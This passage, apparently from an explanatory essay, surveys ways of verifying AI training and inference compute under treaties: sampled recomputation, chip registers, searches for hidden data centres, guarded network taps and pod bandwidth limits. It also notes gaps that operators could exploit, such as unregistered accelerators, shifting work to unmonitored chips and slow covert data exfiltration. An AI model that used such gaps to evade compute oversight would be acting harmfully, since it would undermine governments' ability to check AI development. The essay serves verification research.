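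The AI Act and the California and New York laws do not provide for sampled recomputation. They neither require operators to commit to a log as they work nor let officials rerun random parts of it. No law elsewhere seems to do so either. The Commission could perhaps use its existing powers to request checkpoints and data from a finished run, but it would have no earlier commitment with which to check that the provider had left them unaltered. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Shavit's system could be very effective but that the technology wasn't available yet.

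### Registers, hidden data centres and guards

Auditors can sample only the machines they know about. One unregistered accelerator could run the whole covert job in the example in a month without appearing in any log.

An imperfect register can still be useful, because the accounting itself has large gaps. Even at best, a power meter can't rule out covert use of 5.9% of capacity, or about 59 of the example's 1,000 accelerators. Missing two or three accelerators from the register would add little to that. An accurate register would become more important if meters improved.

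Inspectors can check a register by sampling too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries report where their chips are and that inspectors look for a random selection by serial number. If ten of the example's 1,000 accelerators had left the building, inspectors would have to look for about 260 to have a 95% chance of noticing that any were missing. This method would not detect chips that were never registered.

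Monitors would register every new chip at the factory, record each plant's output, and follow the chips to their owners. Whoever last held a missing chip would be responsible for it. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants that could make sufficiently advanced chips. Chips that operators bought before tracking began are harder to register, and Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions already existed without a central record. Shavit accepts that these older chips limit how small a training run the system can detect, though they should matter less as newer chips outperform them.

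Searching for hidden data centres is less reliable than tracking chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and an AI chip looks much like other computer equipment from a distance. Scher and Thiergart think searches might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. A search that finds only sites that large would miss one with 5,000 H100s, which could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months at 40% utilisation.

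Known sites need physical security because a tap misses any data that leaves by another route. In Cankaya's design, guards and sensors continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cables, the people who enter, the equipment they touch, and any radio signals or sound from the servers. Inspectors also remove randomly chosen optical parts for examination.

Cankaya doesn't expect to block every hidden signal, but thinks operators can be kept from sending more than a few kilobits a second this way. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would take about three and a half years. Short text answers would take far less time to send, so the limit protects better against the loss of a model than against hidden use of one.

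States have accepted intrusive inspections before. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an introduction to Cankaya's design, notes that American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

### Will the work move elsewhere?

Strict monitoring gives an operator a reason to move forbidden work to unmonitored chips. Heim and colleagues expected AI companies to move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted the same rules. Chip registers and shared export controls would reduce the problem but not remove it.

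The objection is strong for small workloads. A company with a few unregistered accelerators could run the example's covert job on them, so a clean audit of the main cluster would show only that the job probably didn't run there. A 10²⁵ FLOP run needs thousands of accelerators for months, and that many are harder to obtain unnoticed.

Better methods for training across many sites would weaken this reply. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such training will lose little efficiency, and conclude that agreements must cover small data centres as well as large ones. Covering small data centres would make an agreement more expensive and require inspectors to visit more companies, but the assumption seems sensible for a treaty meant to last.

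### Switching chips off or sharing a building

Two governments that want to stop AI development could switch off their accelerators. Inspectors can check a data centre's power supply and backup generators, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take less than a year to arrange. The governments could also put the accelerators they want to keep using in one building, where a technician from each side would help set up every server to run an agreed model.

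Both ideas avoid most of the statistics and cryptography, and I see no reason to prefer random audits where either is acceptable.

Switching everything off also ends legal uses, some of which people may depend on. A shared building suits an open model that anyone can download, but a company or an army would not want a rival's technician beside the servers that hold its secret model.

Scher and Thiergart favour a third option, limiting the speed of the connections between pods, which are small groups of perhaps 128 accelerators. Each pod could answer text requests normally but couldn't exchange data fast enough to train efficiently with other pods. Inspectors would check the cables and switches and wouldn't need to see any code.

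One pod at 40% utilisation would take more than six years to do 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is a strong barrier to very large runs. It would not prevent the 720 GPU-hour job, which a single pod could finish in under six hours. The limit would also hamper permitted work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could make it ineffective. Pods may be enough for states that care only about the largest runs, but enforcing rules on particular models or uses still requires logging computation and sampling the log.

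### Coarse monitoring now or precise audits later

One reader of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, argued in a reply that states urgently need an early warning system, which would only have to signal that something looks wrong, without proving what a chip computed. The reader would build verification around coarse classification of workloads, which Baker and colleagues treat as a supplement. Cankaya considers coarse totals too uninformative and wants evidence of every forward pass.

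A precise audit that won't be ready for five years can't deter anyone this year, but states don't have to choose between precise audits and coarse alarms. Regulators could rely on the alarms now while operators start handing over hashes of their records. If the operators keep the records, an auditor with better tools could sample this year's work later.

### Secrets and power

Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to operations with thousands of AI chips, vet every tap and sensor, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Shavit also leaves out personal computers, because policing them would mean watching individual citizens.

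The secure facility poses the greatest risk to secrets, because it handles weights and customer data on machines the auditor supplies. Cankaya says even a few leaked bits could matter there. The facility may need only three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. Cankaya leaves open whether to build one at every site, which creates many places where a leak could happen, or to share one, which requires operators to send secrets out of their own buildings.

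Audits concentrate less power than some alternatives. Under several proposals, chips would stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence, so the regulator could shut down an operator. An auditor that receives only "match" or "mismatch" would not have that power. Verification could also widen access to AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments able to check how exported chips are used might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects an accepted verification method to make AI easier to share.

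### What exists in late 2026

There is no public record of a government or company running a complete audit of this kind. Most of the parts exist separately, at different stages of development.

| Part | State of development |
| --- | --- |
| Exact recomputation | Works in experiments with small models, but the emulator is slow |
| Network taps | Stock exchanges and telephone companies use ordinary taps, but nobody has tested the full version for AI |
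| Removing hidden messages from traffic | Researchers at Rice University did it with a reprogrammed network switch, but a treaty would probably need simpler, fixed hardware |
| Secure facility | Arms-control researchers built small systems that analyse warhead measurements and release only a yes or no |
| Memory wipes | First tests on small hardware |
| AI inspectors | Early demonstrations |

*If you can't trust, then verify* describes most of the remaining work as engineering with existing technology. That seems fair for taps and for checking inference, but optimistic for training, which may be harder to cover, according to the essay. It suggests that newer training methods could help by dividing the work among "islands" of computers that exchange results only occasionally. An auditor might then be able to rerun one island's work instead of the whole cluster's, but the rerun would still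 have to reproduce the original results exactly.

Few people work on these problems. Cankaya says the field lacks staff and a shared plan. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing taps and memory wipes and is hiring. Little public information about funding is available. Baker and colleagues suggest that money could come from government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency, and that companies could volunteer for pilots.

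A pilot could begin before there is a treaty. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts, help each other check them, and let outside groups practise inspecting chips. Even one company doing this for a month could measure how often honest work fails a check at full scale, which is a figure all the proposals need and still lack.
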